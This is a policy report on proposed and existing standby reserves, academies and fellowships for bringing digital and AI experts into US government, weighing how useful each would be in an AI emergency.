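# Standby reserves for bringing digital and AI experts into government in an emergency

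## What a standby reserve of experts is and why one was proposed for AI

A standby reserve is a pool of people with other jobs who have agreed in advance to work for government when asked. Armed forces keep reserves of soldiers this way. Since 2020, several American bodies have proposed civilian versions for software engineers, cybersecurity specialists and AI researchers, whom government finds hard to hire. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the national security agencies. The reserve would consist of "top non-governmental experts", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

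Running such a reserve takes four steps. First, government enrols people, who state their skills and accept terms on pay and length of service. Second, officials vet them by checking their identity and background and looking for conflicts of interest. If the work involves classified information, officials also grant a security clearance, which is official permission to see that information after a background investigation. Third, government keeps the pool current, because people change employers, let skills lapse and buy shares in new companies, and their clearances and computer accounts expire. Fourth, it calls people up when it needs them. The formal decision to do so is called activation. A member is anyone enrolled, whether or not they are currently working for government.

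A reserve exists mainly so that government can do the slow work of enrolment, vetting and upkeep in quiet times. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the federal commission that proposed a reserve of digital experts in 2020, complained in *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of its March 2021 final report, that federal hiring is cumbersome and that slow security clearances hold back every other reform. A reserve lets government complete background investigations before it needs the results, though each investigation takes just as long. If officials enrol people but neglect the vetting and upkeep, they have only a list of contacts and will still face most of the delay when they use it.

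### How a reserve differs from other ways of getting experts

Government ordinarily gets digital and AI expertise by hiring permanent staff. On 30 July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, told agencies to write dedicated hiring plans for AI, cybersecurity and software posts, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. Permanent staff are already in place when an emergency starts, and they know the agency. But government has to pay them all year and compete with private salaries to hire them, and it can't keep every speciality on the payroll in case a future emergency requires it.

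A fixed-term fellowship, unlike a reserve, requires people to leave their jobs and work full time for a set period. The US Tech Force, for example, is to place about a thousand engineers in federal agencies, and many of them will probably move to private companies when the programme ends, according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*. In its *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the NSCAI praised two earlier organisations with full-time temporary posts, the US Digital Service and the Defense Digital Service, and proposed a reserve as an alternative for experts who cannot or do not want to work full time.

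Contractors do a good deal of government's technical work already. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told Fox Business of a "very heavy reliance on contractors and consultants", and named Palantir, a data analytics company, as one that has deployed its technology well inside government. The NSCAI objected that an agency which relies only on contractors ends up unable to understand the technology it is buying. For an emergency there is a more practical difference: the company picks the people, and the contract fixes what they may do. (A retainer that obliges a firm to send staff on demand comes close to a standby reserve, except that the firm still does the choosing.)

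Outside advisers are usually unpaid, and their role ends once they have given their opinions. For example, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended principles for the ethical use of AI in 2019. A board like that can advise a department on a failing system, but its members do not fix it.

### The commission behind the idea, and what it found

Congress created the NSCAI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, as an independent commission to work out how the United States should develop AI for national security. It had 15 commissioners and dissolved in October 2021, so it could recommend institutions but not build them. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, as his deputy. VentureBeat's *Tech execs urge Washington to accelerate AI adoption for national security* (2020)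 highlighted three other members: Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The commission also included former officials, such as Mignon Clyburn, who had spent nine years on the Federal Communications Commission, and academics, such as José-Marie Griffiths, a university president who led the work on the federal workforce. This mix matters for a reserve because some commissioners helped to run the companies whose employees government would want to borrow. They knew the supply of talent at first hand, and they had an interest in how government used it.

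Griffiths described the workforce inquiry to a House subcommittee in September 2020 (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). Her team had held 11 working groups and interviewed more than 150 specialists in AI and personnel management from government, companies and universities. She said that when an organisation failed to adopt AI, the cause was almost always a lack of qualified engineers and of senior leaders who could set priorities and cut through red tape. When an agency could not buy the software it needed, its purchasing staff often did not understand the product. She also thought agencies could make only incremental changes on their own and would need Congress for anything larger.

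Six months later the commissioners called an "alarming talent deficit" in the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies the greatest obstacle to making the country "AI-ready" by 2025. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that a few new posts for Silicon Valley technologists would not be enough.

The NSCAI said that salaries, slow hiring and slow clearances made it hard for the government to recruit technologists. A bigger obstacle, it said, was the belief, too often correct, that technologists in government will struggle to do meaningful work with modern computing tools. A reserve does not by itself solve this problem, because part-time engineers would face the same old systems as permanent staff, with less time to get round them. The commissioners' proposal at least partly addressed this by having a central office provide the reserve with its own development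 environment and tools.

The commission made two proposals because it had found two gaps. The reserve was meant to fill the first, which concerned mid-career experts. Until the spring of 2020, everything the commission had recommended was aimed at people willing to work for government full time. But its conversations with industry and academia had indicated that many others would help, out of civic duty or interest in the missions, if they did not have to leave their own field even temporarily. Clyburn told the House subcommittee that many of the country's best technologists were in this position.

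That is reasonable evidence that a pool of willing people exists but poor evidence of its size, because the commissioners offered no count and cited no survey. People who are interested in a few weeks of agreeable work each year also might not come to Washington on two days' notice.

The other gap was in recruiting people at the start of their careers. Government already ran scholarship-for-service schemes, which pay for a degree in return for a period of public employment. The NSCAI found that CyberCorps, the scheme for cybersecurity, had produced an average of 275 graduates a year between 2015 and 2019. SMART, the Defense Department's scheme for scientists and engineers, had averaged 315 a year from 2016 to 2019, and only about half of its 2019 awards went to digital subjects. Expanding the schemes would help, but the whole country was short of computer scientists. By the commission's figures,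 there were more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020 and about 71,000 new computer science graduates a year. The commission also objected that graduates of the schemes arrived one by one, without the shared training or professional culture that military academies give officers. It therefore proposed a Digital Service Academy, a federal university for civil servants.

In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) presented the academy and the reserve together as "Two Bold Workforce Moves" and warned that short-term volunteers are no substitute for full-time employees. Both proposals were meant to address the everyday adoption of AI by departments that lack people who understand it, not an emergency.

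### Routine help and emergency help

The proposals can be confusing because the word "reserve" suggests mobilisation, but while some sponsors want extra people for a crisis, others want them for ordinary digital projects.

The reserve proposed by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence would do ordinary project work. Its members would teach, sort and acquire data, help to guide projects and advise on technical solutions. In the commission's invented example, the chronic disease centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, makes a non-urgent request for a better database and some staff training. A full-time team leader checks her group's workload and agrees to help. Four members then spend 14 days on the database, and two spend ten days on the training. The commission proposed three measures for Congress, none of which concerns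 speed: how many technologists take part each year, how agencies rate the results, and how members rate them.

Another commission, the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, which Congress had asked to study how Americans serve their country, published its final report in March 2020. In a passage quoted in *Commission suggests creating reserve force of civilian cybersecurity experts*, a news item from the American Security Council Foundation, the commission proposed that agencies should be able to call up cybersecurity experts "at times of greatest need". Members would be former government workers, and agencies would pay them and maintain their clearances. This pool is smaller than the country's technologists at large, but its members have already been vetted once and know how an agency works.

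These ideas reached Congress at about the same time. In May 2020, according to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Joint Commission Workforce Statement* (2020), the leaders of both commissions and of a third, on cybersecurity, jointly asked the armed services committees in writing to act on the national security workforce. The NSCAI published its own reserve proposal two months later. Even after the order of June 2026, it is still unclear whether a reserve is meant for recruitment or for temporary help. The White House listed the new AI reserve among measures for the "talent pipeline", a recruitment term, while the lawyer Barbee-Garrett (2026), in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, took it to mean private-sector help as needed.

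A reserve's purpose affects nearly every choice in its design. Suppose a reserve has a thousand members who each work 38 days a year, the NSCAI's minimum. Together they supply 38,000 days, or about 146 person-years of 261 working days each. Person-years are a good measure of the reserve's value for modernising databases. But if the work is spread evenly over the year, only about 146 members are working on any given day, on scattered projects. For an AI emergency (an event caused by an AI system, or by its misuse, that needs expert government action within days or weeks), the relevant measure is ready capacity, meaning the number of members who could be doing useful work by a given day after activation. Ready capacity can be very low even in a reserve that supplies many person-years.

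Vetting also differs between routine and emergency work. Much routine work is unclassified, as the NSCAI pointed out, so a new member can start on it while waiting for clearance. In an emergency, the work may be classified from the start, and a member still waiting for clearance would be of little use.

A reserve would also be difficult for employers. A company can plan around an engineer who is away two or three days a month, but it will find it much harder to lose her for six weeks with no notice, especially if the same event has hit the company. The difficulty is worse for AI, because the people who best understand a failing model probably work for the frontier developer that built it (frontier developers are the companies that make the most capable AI models). The commissioners proposed that members identify their own conflicts of interest and step aside. That would do little harm on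 a database project, where someone else can do the job, but in an emergency involving one company's model it could exclude the people government most needs to hear from.

There is a decent argument that one reserve should do both routine and emergency work. Members who worked in an agency last spring have active accounts, recent clearances and colleagues who remember them, so routine service covers much of the upkeep that an emergency reserve would otherwise have to pay for separately. If government never uses a pool of experts, addresses go out of date and members lose interest. Military reserves combine the two kinds of work, with regular training days and a duty to mobilise. The NSCAI copied the reservist's calendar and the legal protection of the reservist's civilian job, but not the duty to mobilise. Without that duty, serving 38 days a year is a useful part-time government job, but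 members might not come when called in an emergency.

### The designs, and the question to put to them

Five designs cover most of what governments have tried or proposed:

- The National Reserve Digital Corps is the NSCAI's part-time reserve, whose members would work for government at least 38 days a year.
- The Digital Service Academy would give students a free degree in return for years in the civil service, so it is a source of permanent staff and not strictly a standby reserve.
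- The National Defense Executive Reserve puts business executives on call to help run government in a national emergency.
- Cyber reserves, which Estonia and the European Union have as well as the United States, call up experts after a cyberattack.
- The AI National Security Strategic Reserve is the one that the President ordered in 2026, with the job of creating it assigned to OPM, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026).

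In an AI emergency, a standby reserve's ready capacity is the number of members who can do useful work by a given day. It is the product of three numbers: how many members government calls, the turnout rate (the share of those called who report for work), and the share of those reporting who can be useful by that day. Suppose government calls 500 members and 40 per cent turn out, so 200 report for work. If half of those are still waiting on day seven for access to a secure network, ready capacity that day is 100. Enrolling more people raises only the first number. The turnout rate depends on what members have promised and what their employers will accept, and the last share depends largely on how much of the vetting and upkeep officials finished before the call.

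## The National Reserve Digital Corps: experts who serve a set number of days a year

In July 2020, the NSCAI set its minimum at 38 days a year, the average for American military reservists, who typically serve two or three days a month plus one block of 14 days. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, told reporters that members of the civilian corps would serve two days a month and 14 days during the summer, according to Federal News Network.

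Members would be special government employees, who can work for the federal government for at most 130 days in any 365 and are subject to lighter ethics rules than permanent staff. They could therefore work up to 92 days beyond the minimum, but the commission left longer postings to individual agreement.

### Nodes, and the office that runs them

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the President's budget, would run the corps as a set of "nodes". OMB would choose one full-time government employee for each node to recruit and lead a team. Leaders could build their teams around any theme. In the commission's example of the chronic disease centre, the leader chose health data and found her members across the country through professional contacts and online job boards.

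OMB would handle background checks, clearances, tax forms, and funding for recruitment and travel. Node leaders, rather than OMB, would decide who was qualified. Members would otherwise only have to pass a background check and not work for a foreign government. Foreign nationals could join, although they ordinarily cannot hold a US security clearance.

Letting node leaders choose members makes sense in a field where many good people lack the usual credentials, and it should be faster than a central competition. But the commission wanted to start with only five nodes, so the corps' skills would at first depend heavily on whom those five leaders knew.

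Agencies could bring a project to a node leader or to OMB, and node leaders could also start projects that no agency had requested. OMB could direct a node to take on a project, which is the closest the design comes to activation. But the order would bind the node, not its members, so in an emergency the node leader would still have to call members and ask who was free.

Agencies would pay for their projects, including the members' time. This is a reasonable way to ration help with databases, because an agency that has to pay will think about whether it needs the work. It's a drawback in an emergency, because the affected agency would have to find the money in its own budget before anyone started.

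### What members would get

Mignon Clyburn, one of the commissioners, said money was one of the biggest barriers to full-time government service, according to Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Pushes New Programs to Recruit Tech-Savvy Talent into DOD* (2020). A part-time corps avoids this barrier because members keep their private salaries. Eric Schmidt, the chair, said at a Brookings Institution event that very many people wanted to serve but had found "no program that makes sense to them", MeriTalk reported.

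The commission also proposed an education benefit of up to $50,000 per member for AI-related conferences, courses and degrees, or for student loans. The commissioners expected this to appeal especially to new practitioners trying to establish themselves. They are probably right, since a senior researcher at a frontier developer is unlikely to join for this benefit.

To start the corps, the commission asked Congress for $16 million over two years to cover administration, scholarships and education benefits. If all of it went to the $50,000 benefit, it would cover 320 members. The actual number would be lower because the money also had to pay for scholarships, and the commission estimated that existing government scholarship programs cost about $70,000 per student per year. The commission set no membership target, but the budget was only large enough for a pilot.

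### How long members commit

Several press accounts, including one in MeriTalk, said that members would sign up for five years. Another, quoted by the consulting firm WestExec, described service of "five years at 38 days a year". In the commission's own text, only members who accept a corps scholarship owe five years.

The scholarship would work like the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which pays for a student's degree in return for military service. Universities would choose students by competition, and the corps would pay their full tuition for up to four years. Students would work in government for six weeks in each of three summers and start the clearance process at least two years before graduating. After graduation they would take ordinary jobs and serve in the corps part time for five years. The commission's example includes Michael, a data analyst at a healthcare company who graduated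 three years ago and does corps projects on the side.

Work probably added to the confusion on the press call when he described the reserve as a scheme in which people "get a full ride, they graduate", and then join companies like Google while serving 38 days a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine also described it as part-time service in exchange for tuition. Both descriptions fit the scholarship holders but leave out the mid-career experts who were the main reason for the corps. Scholarship holders and Digital Service Academy graduates would both owe five years of service, but scholarship holders would serve part-time, for at least 190 days in total, while academy graduates would serve full-time, for about 1,300 days.

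The commission's plan puts the stronger obligation on the wrong people for an emergency. Scholarship holders would be committed for a fixed term and would have a clearance and 18 weeks' experience inside agencies, but they would be in their twenties and fairly junior. An experienced engineer who joined mid-career would owe 38 days a year but could leave whenever she chose.

### Final report and the limits of part-time help

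In its final report of March 2021, the NSCAI kept the 38 days a year and the special government employee status, but proposed that each reservist belong to a "Digital Corps" within a department. Departments would set up these corps, modeled on the Army's Medical Corps, to recruit, train and manage their technical staff. Under the 2020 design, members moved from project to project with no commitment to any one agency. The later version seems better for emergencies, because a member who returns to the same department each year knows its systems and people.

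Both versions repeat the commissioners' caveat that part-time members do not replace full-time staff. The commissioners didn't explain why, but their database example makes the reason fairly clear. If the database fails a month after the four members return to their jobs, the agency needs someone on staff who understands what they changed.

The commissioners mostly had in mind tasks that someone can finish in a couple of weeks and hand over, from teaching to building links between government and industry. Even in an emergency, permanent staff have to explain the failing system to the newcomers, give them access and act on what they find.

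### The bills in Congress

Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, brought the idea to Congress in bills to create a National Digital Reserve Corps, reversing the order of "Reserve" and "Digital" in the name. They introduced the first, H.R. 4818, in 2021. In January 2023 they reworked it as H.R. 162, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023), which differs from the commission's design in most of its terms.

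| | NSCAI design, July 2020 | U.S. House of Representatives bill, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Office of Management and Budget, through nodes | General Services Administration |
| Minimum service | 38 days a year | 30 days a year |
| Length of commitment | No fixed term; five years for scholarship holders | Three years |
| Who judges members' skills | Node leaders | General Services Administration |
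| Pay | Agencies pay for members' time; no cap given | At most $10,000 a year |
| Education | Up to $50,000 each, plus scholarships | Training costs, at the host's discretion |
| Job protection | Same as military reservists | At least the same as military reservists |
| Refusing an appointment | No penalty | Removal and a fine |
| Money for the corps | $16 million over two years | $30 million, available until fiscal year 2025 |

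The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much of federal purchasing, would replace both OMB and the node leaders. Its Administrator would recruit members, set standards for them (including educational attainment), assign them to agencies, and make sure they get and keep security clearances. Central standards make it easier to know what a member can do, but they could also shut out people without degrees. The NSCAI had complained that federal hiring already served this group badly.

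The $10,000 cap works out to about $333 a day for 30 days, or roughly $87,000 a year full-time. Few AI engineers would join for that pay, so the bill relies, as the commission did, on people who want to serve and can keep their main salary. Without the $50,000 education benefit or the scholarships, the corps would also have less to offer people early in their careers.

The $30 million is only an authorisation, so Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Paying a member the maximum for three years costs $30,000, so the full sum would pay 1,000 members for one three-year term if GSA spent nothing on staff, vetting or training. GSA also had up to a year after enactment to begin recruiting, so the money could have run out well before the first members finished their terms.

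The commission proposed no penalty for members who refused an appointment. Under the bill, a member who refuses an appointment, or accepts it and doesn't do the work, would leave the corps and pay a fine after a hearing. The fine would equal what GSA had spent on the member's training plus the difference between the pay for the full three-year term and the pay received so far. GSA could waive the fine, and it would not apply in cases of death or disability.

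If GSA pays the maximum, a member who refuses the first appointment would owe up to $30,000 plus training costs, while one who refuses near the end, having earned $28,000, would owe $2,000 plus training costs. The fine is therefore smallest for the most experienced members. A well-paid engineer could probably afford it at any stage, so I expect it to do more to discourage people who join for the free training than to compel anyone to turn up.

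### Longer service in an emergency

Gonzales presented the bill partly as a response to ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays. In *Representatives Robin Kelly, Tony Gonzales Introduce Bill to Form National Digital Reserve* (Office of Rep. Robin Kelly, 2023), he argued that the government lacked the workforce to combat it. But the tasks in the bill are mostly the commission's ordinary project work, with cybersecurity services added. The bill has no emergency clause and sets no deadline for members to report after a call.

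GSA could still keep members for longer than 30 days. The sponsors' statement describes service of 30 days a year, but the bill makes 30 days a minimum. GSA would "activate and deactivate reservists as necessary" and decide when each assignment ends. The penalty covers refusal of any appointment, with no exemption for someone who has already served 30 days that year, so on a plain reading GSA could call a member back in an emergency and fine her if she refused. This isn't certain, because each member would sign an agreement setting out further rights and obligations, and GSA could limit extra service there.

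An appointment ends automatically once a member has worked for the federal government on 130 of the previous 365 days. A member who had served 30 days in the spring could work at most 100 more, or 20 working weeks. The bill has no exception for longer emergencies.

Pay would be a bigger obstacle, because a member can earn at most $10,000 a year, however many days she works. If she earned it all in her first 30 days, she would work the other 100 unpaid. If GSA spread the money over 130 days, she would get about $77 a day, or less than $10 an hour. Her employer would also be without her for months. GSA might have the power to order members to serve that long, but it seems very unlikely to fine those who declined, and any sensible emergency version of the bill would lift the cap.

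The 130-day limit also temporarily excludes people who have just left government. GSA could not appoint anyone who had been a federal employee for 130 days or more in the past year, so a full-time official who resigned would have to wait six to eight months, depending on whether GSA counted working days or calendar days. Officials who have just left are the most likely to have a recent clearance and to know how an agency works.

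In June 2024 Gonzales proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118-36* (2024). It kept the three years, the 30 days, the pay cap and the fine, and extended the corps to the Postal Service and the Executive Office of the President. Some of the other changes would have made the corps harder to use quickly. For example, the amendment dropped a waiver in the 2023 bill that let GSA appoint members without following most of the rules for competitive federal hiring. Without it, GSA might have had to run a competition to appoint people it had already recruited.

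The amendment also barred serving members from seeing proprietary or confidential information of commercial value to their employers. This is a sensible protection for ordinary projects, and firmer than the commission's reliance on members to declare their own conflicts, but it could severely limit the corps in an AI emergency. If a frontier developer's model were the cause, details of its training and safeguards would be valuable to every rival, so engineers from those rivals could not look at them. Read literally, the bar would also cover the developer's own staff, since the information has commercial value to their employer too. That would leave mainly academics and people at firms that do not compete in AI.

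### Fate of the proposals

Congress did not take up the corps when the commission first proposed it. MeriTalk noted that neither chamber's 2020 defence bill included the reserve or the academy. *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence releases Second Quarterly Report* (2020), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, had said Congress was likely to look favourably on many of the 35 actions in the July 2020 document.

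Gonzales introduced H.R. 4818 on 29 July 2021, and it died in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, according to LegiScan's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021). H.R. 162 went to the same committee, by then renamed Oversight and Accountability, on 9 January 2023. Gonzales introduced H.R. 3855 on 6 June 2023, and it went to that committee and to Armed Services. LegiScan's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023) lists no action on either bill after referral. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

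H.R. 4818 and H.R. 3855 each had 12 sponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans, so lack of support from one party doesn't explain why they died in committee. Most bills die there, so the committees' inaction is weak evidence about the proposal's merits.

The 2024 amendment had a more obvious potential opponent, because it would have taken its $30 million from the operating budget of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It does not appear to have become law, and it is unclear whether the House ever voted on it or whether anyone has introduced a successor in the current Congress (2025–2026). Nobody has run a corps on these terms, so there are no figures on how many technologists would accept 30 or 38 days a year, or how many would come if the government asked for more.

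## The Digital Service Academy: training civil servants years ahead

Alongside the reserve corps, the NSCAI proposed a federal university, the United States Digital Service Academy, which would train people who had not yet started a career and so had none to interrupt, as reservists might be reluctant to do. Its graduates would be permanent staff, but as with the reserve, government would recruit, train and vet them before it needed them.

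### How the academy would work

The NSCAI modelled the digital academy on the five military academies. Their students pay no fees and owe service afterwards, and their graduates make up 15 to 20 per cent of each service's new junior officers and a disproportionate share of its senior leaders. The digital academy would also offer free tuition, room and board, but its students would be civilians. One reason, Robert Work said, was that the military academies already produce about 200 graduates a year in similar subjects, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

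An independent federal agency would run the school, so that no single department could shape it to its own needs. Like any other American university, it would need regional accreditation so that employers and graduate schools would recognise its degrees. Students could major in fields such as AI, cybersecurity, software engineering or computational biology, and combine them with subjects like economics or philosophy.

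In their first summer, students would work at a company. In the second year they would choose a major and apply for a security clearance, then spend the summer in two government agencies. Starting the third year would commit them to five years of government service. After another summer at a company, they would rank their preferred agencies and career fields, and the academy would match them with vacancies, within limits that an interagency board set each year for each department. The commission wanted everyone to graduate with at least a secret clearance, the middle of the three main levels.

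Graduates would start at GS-7, the seventh of 15 grades on the main federal pay scale, and could rise quickly to GS-11. The starting grade looks low. In October 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, held a half-day discussion of the academy with 15 technology leaders, mostly from federal agencies. Two of them said agencies already paid digital staff at GS-9 or above, according to GAO's *Digital Services* (2021). If they were right, graduates would have started at least two grades below their digital colleagues.

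The first class would have 500 students. The commission asked Congress for $40 million over two years to cover administration only, and left the cost of land and buildings open. Its final report envisaged a mix of government and private funding. If the academy spent $70,000 a year on each student, as the existing scholarship schemes do, four classes of 500 would cost roughly $140 million a year to run, before any spending on a campus.

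### Six years to the first graduates

Only Congress could create and fund the agency, so the timetable starts with a law. In the first two years the agency would find a site, hire faculty, put up the first buildings, get the host state's permission to grant degrees, and reach "candidate" status with an accreditor. Classes would begin at the start of the third year, and the school would complete its accreditation during the first students' four years of study. Those students would graduate six years after the President signed the law, though the commission allowed for seven.

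| Step | Law signed in summer 2021 | Law signed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of preparation end | Summer 2023 | December 2028 |
| First 500 students arrive | Autumn 2023 | Autumn 2029 |
| First class commits to five years' service | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2031 |
| First graduates start work | Summer 2027 | Summer 2033 |
| Five classes (at most 2,500 people) are serving at once | 2031 | 2037 |
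| First graduates complete their service | 2032 | 2038 |

Under the plan, if a law passed now, the academy's first students could graduate at the end of 2032 at the earliest, and only if they started in January 2029 instead of waiting for the autumn. Even if Congress had acted within months of the commission's final report, the first class would still be in its last year of study today.

Some of this time is avoidable. A white paper from AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics, proposed opening the academy beside a research university and using its classrooms and housing during construction. That might save a year. Several participants in GAO's discussion thought a master's degree would suit agencies better than a bachelor's because agencies need people who can lead projects. Although they did not suggest it to save time, a two-year master's would also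 shorten the wait by two years. With both changes, a law signed in December 2026 could produce graduates in 2030, so the government would need other sources of help for an AI emergency before then.

### What a new graduate could do in an emergency

A graduate's main advantage would be that she already worked in government. She would have an account on the agency's network, a security clearance and a salary. She would not need an employer's permission to help, and she would be unlikely to own shares in the company under investigation. Most reservists would lack at least one of these advantages when called up.

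She would do junior work, though, such as collecting and cleaning logs, writing test scripts, running a suspect model on a set of prompts, or finding out which of the agency's systems use it. She could probably also explain a technical briefing to managers who couldn't follow it. But she could not judge whether a frontier developer's account of a failure was plausible, or whether a model was safe to switch back on. Those judgements take years of experience with such models, and she would have had only two summers in companies. With only a secret clearance, she also could not see top-secret material, which would probably include intelligence about a foreign attack.

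One participant in GAO's discussion pointed out that agencies need in-house digital staff to train and supervise interns. New graduates would need training and supervision too, but in an emergency the senior engineers who could supervise them would be an agency's busiest staff. The academy would also spread each class across the government, so few agencies would have more than a handful of graduates, although classmates might know whom to call in other departments.

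Graduates would be much more useful to an emergency reserve after their five years. The commission wanted them to be able to join the reserve corps at that point, when they would be about 27 and have a clearance and good knowledge of at least one agency. Under the timetable above, the first of them could have joined in 2032. If Congress acted now, the first could join in 2038.

### The case for scholarships instead

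One objection to the academy is that government could get staff years sooner by paying students at existing universities. A student given a scholarship halfway through a degree could start work in two years, and government would not have to build a campus. The commission partly conceded this, saying that with more funding the existing schemes "could quickly increase the digital talent in government service". CyberCorps found government jobs for 92 to 95 per cent of its graduates and had placed about 3,600 of them since 2001. The commission recommended another 185 scholarships a year across CyberCorps and the Defense Department's SMART scheme, at a cost of $13 million.

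The commission still wanted an academy, partly because the schemes were small and narrow. CyberCorps covers only cybersecurity, and SMART serves only the Defense Department. "Existing programs will not bring enough digital talent into the public service workforce," Commissioner Mignon Clyburn told a House subcommittee in September 2020, according to MeriTalk. This argument is weak because Congress could broaden and enlarge the schemes. At $70,000 each, 500 more scholarships would cost $35 million a year.

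The final report also based its case for an academy on the national shortage of digital talent, which meant that government could not "recruit its way out". An academy would ease that shortage only if its students would not otherwise have studied computing, and a free, selective university would probably attract many who would have studied it anyway.

The remaining argument is that academy graduates, unlike scholarship holders, would share a professional culture. The commission expected them to change their agencies as they rose. The record of the military academies partly supports this, though they also select ambitious people who might have risen anyway. A professional culture takes decades to spread, so this is a reason to build an academy for the long-term health of the civil service, but it would do little for emergencies in the next ten years.

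After both chambers left the academy out of their 2020 defence bills, House members questioned the commissioners again at a joint hearing in March 2021, days after the final report. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, urged support for the commission's plans at a Brookings Institution event, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had asked GAO for its study. GAO reported the participants' views without recommending for or against an academy, and said that finding the right size would require further analysis. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023, Congress then created a Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy. Congress sided with the objectors on this point, because despite its name the new academy is a scholarship scheme for students at existing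 universities.

Scholarships and academies both depend on agencies being able to take in graduates. The White House budget office limits how many staff each agency may employ, and participants in GAO's discussion said that an agency near its limit could not hire graduates even with a bigger budget. One participant's agency had hired AI specialists before it had projects or suitable systems for them, and most of them left. Another said that bringing in a new employee took nine months on average. The academy's plan would allow just about enough time for this, because students would choose their agencies at the start of their final year.

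### Programmes that hired people directly

While the academy remained a proposal, the Biden and Trump administrations both hired technologists directly. GSA announced the U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers, on 30 August 2021. The first 40 fellows started at 13 agencies in June 2022 (GSA, 2022). The corps hired close to 90 people across its first two cohorts, according to *Celebrating USDC Second Anniversary with New Impact Stories* (U.S. Digital Corps, 2023). Another 70 joined in 2024, and ExecutiveGov reported that over 40 of them would work on AI-related projects.

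The corps was small, but 97 per cent of its 2022 cohort stayed for the full two years, and 95 per cent of those who finished planned to remain in the civil service, according to GSA. This is good evidence that young technologists will stay in government if the work suits them, but weaker evidence about retention in a programme ten times the size, which could not be as selective.

The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in the year from October 2023, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. In December 2025, under the Trump administration, OPM launched the US Tech Force, aiming for a first cohort of about 1,000 people in two-year posts. OPM planned a pilot wave by spring 2026 and the start of the first full cohort by September.

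OPM found candidates quickly. By mid-April 2026 it had sent agencies the names of just over 700 applicants it had screened, whom any participating agency could hire, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. But in May agencies had hired only about 200 people, ten of whom had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500, half the target, by 17 November. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, gave the November figure at a conference that day, and *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (FedScoop, 2026) and *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) both reported it. If agencies keep up the pace since June of nearly 90 people a month, they will reach 1,000 in about May 2027.

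The delay was therefore mostly inside the agencies. Kupor called federal hiring a "heavyweight process" and said OPM had had to clear up confusion among agencies' personnel officials about how the usual rules applied, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that bringing in candidates takes a long time even after the Tech Force supplies them. Pete Waterman, a GSA official, blamed federal hiring's preference for veterans. A standby reserve could have the same problem, because OPM had a list of screened people in April and almost none of them were at work a month later.

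The Tech Force was still far quicker than the academy could have been. In 11 months it put 500 people to work, as many as the academy would have admitted in its first class. Those recruits owe two years each, or 1,000 person-years in total, while 500 academy graduates would owe 2,500. Both figures are small beside the government's recent losses. Nearly 20,000 federal IT workers have left under the Trump administration, a net loss of about 16,700 after new hires, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). The Tech Force had offset about 3 per cent of that net loss by November, and would offset about 6 per cent if it reached its full target.

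The part of the Tech Force most like a standby reserve is a plan to borrow experienced managers from companies, which would nominate employees to take unpaid leave and work temporarily in government. The partner companies include the frontier developers OpenAI and xAI, so the plan could bring in expertise that recent graduates lack. OPM expected the first manager to arrive around the start of June 2026, nearly six months after the Tech Force launched, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*.

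## The National Defense Executive Reserve: executives on call for a national emergency

Since the 1950s, the federal government has had legal authority to borrow managers from companies. The National Defense Executive Reserve enrols executives and other private experts, gives them some training each year, and would put them in senior federal posts in a national emergency. Its members promise to come when called, which the NSCAI never asked of its reservists.

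### The law and the presidents' orders

The reserve's legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the president could direct industry towards defence needs. The original act provided for a voluntary reserve of business executives, according to Neenan and Nicastro's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report. The power is now in section 710(e), which lets the president set up and train "a nucleus executive reserve for employment in executive positions in Government". Members may claim travel and daily expenses.

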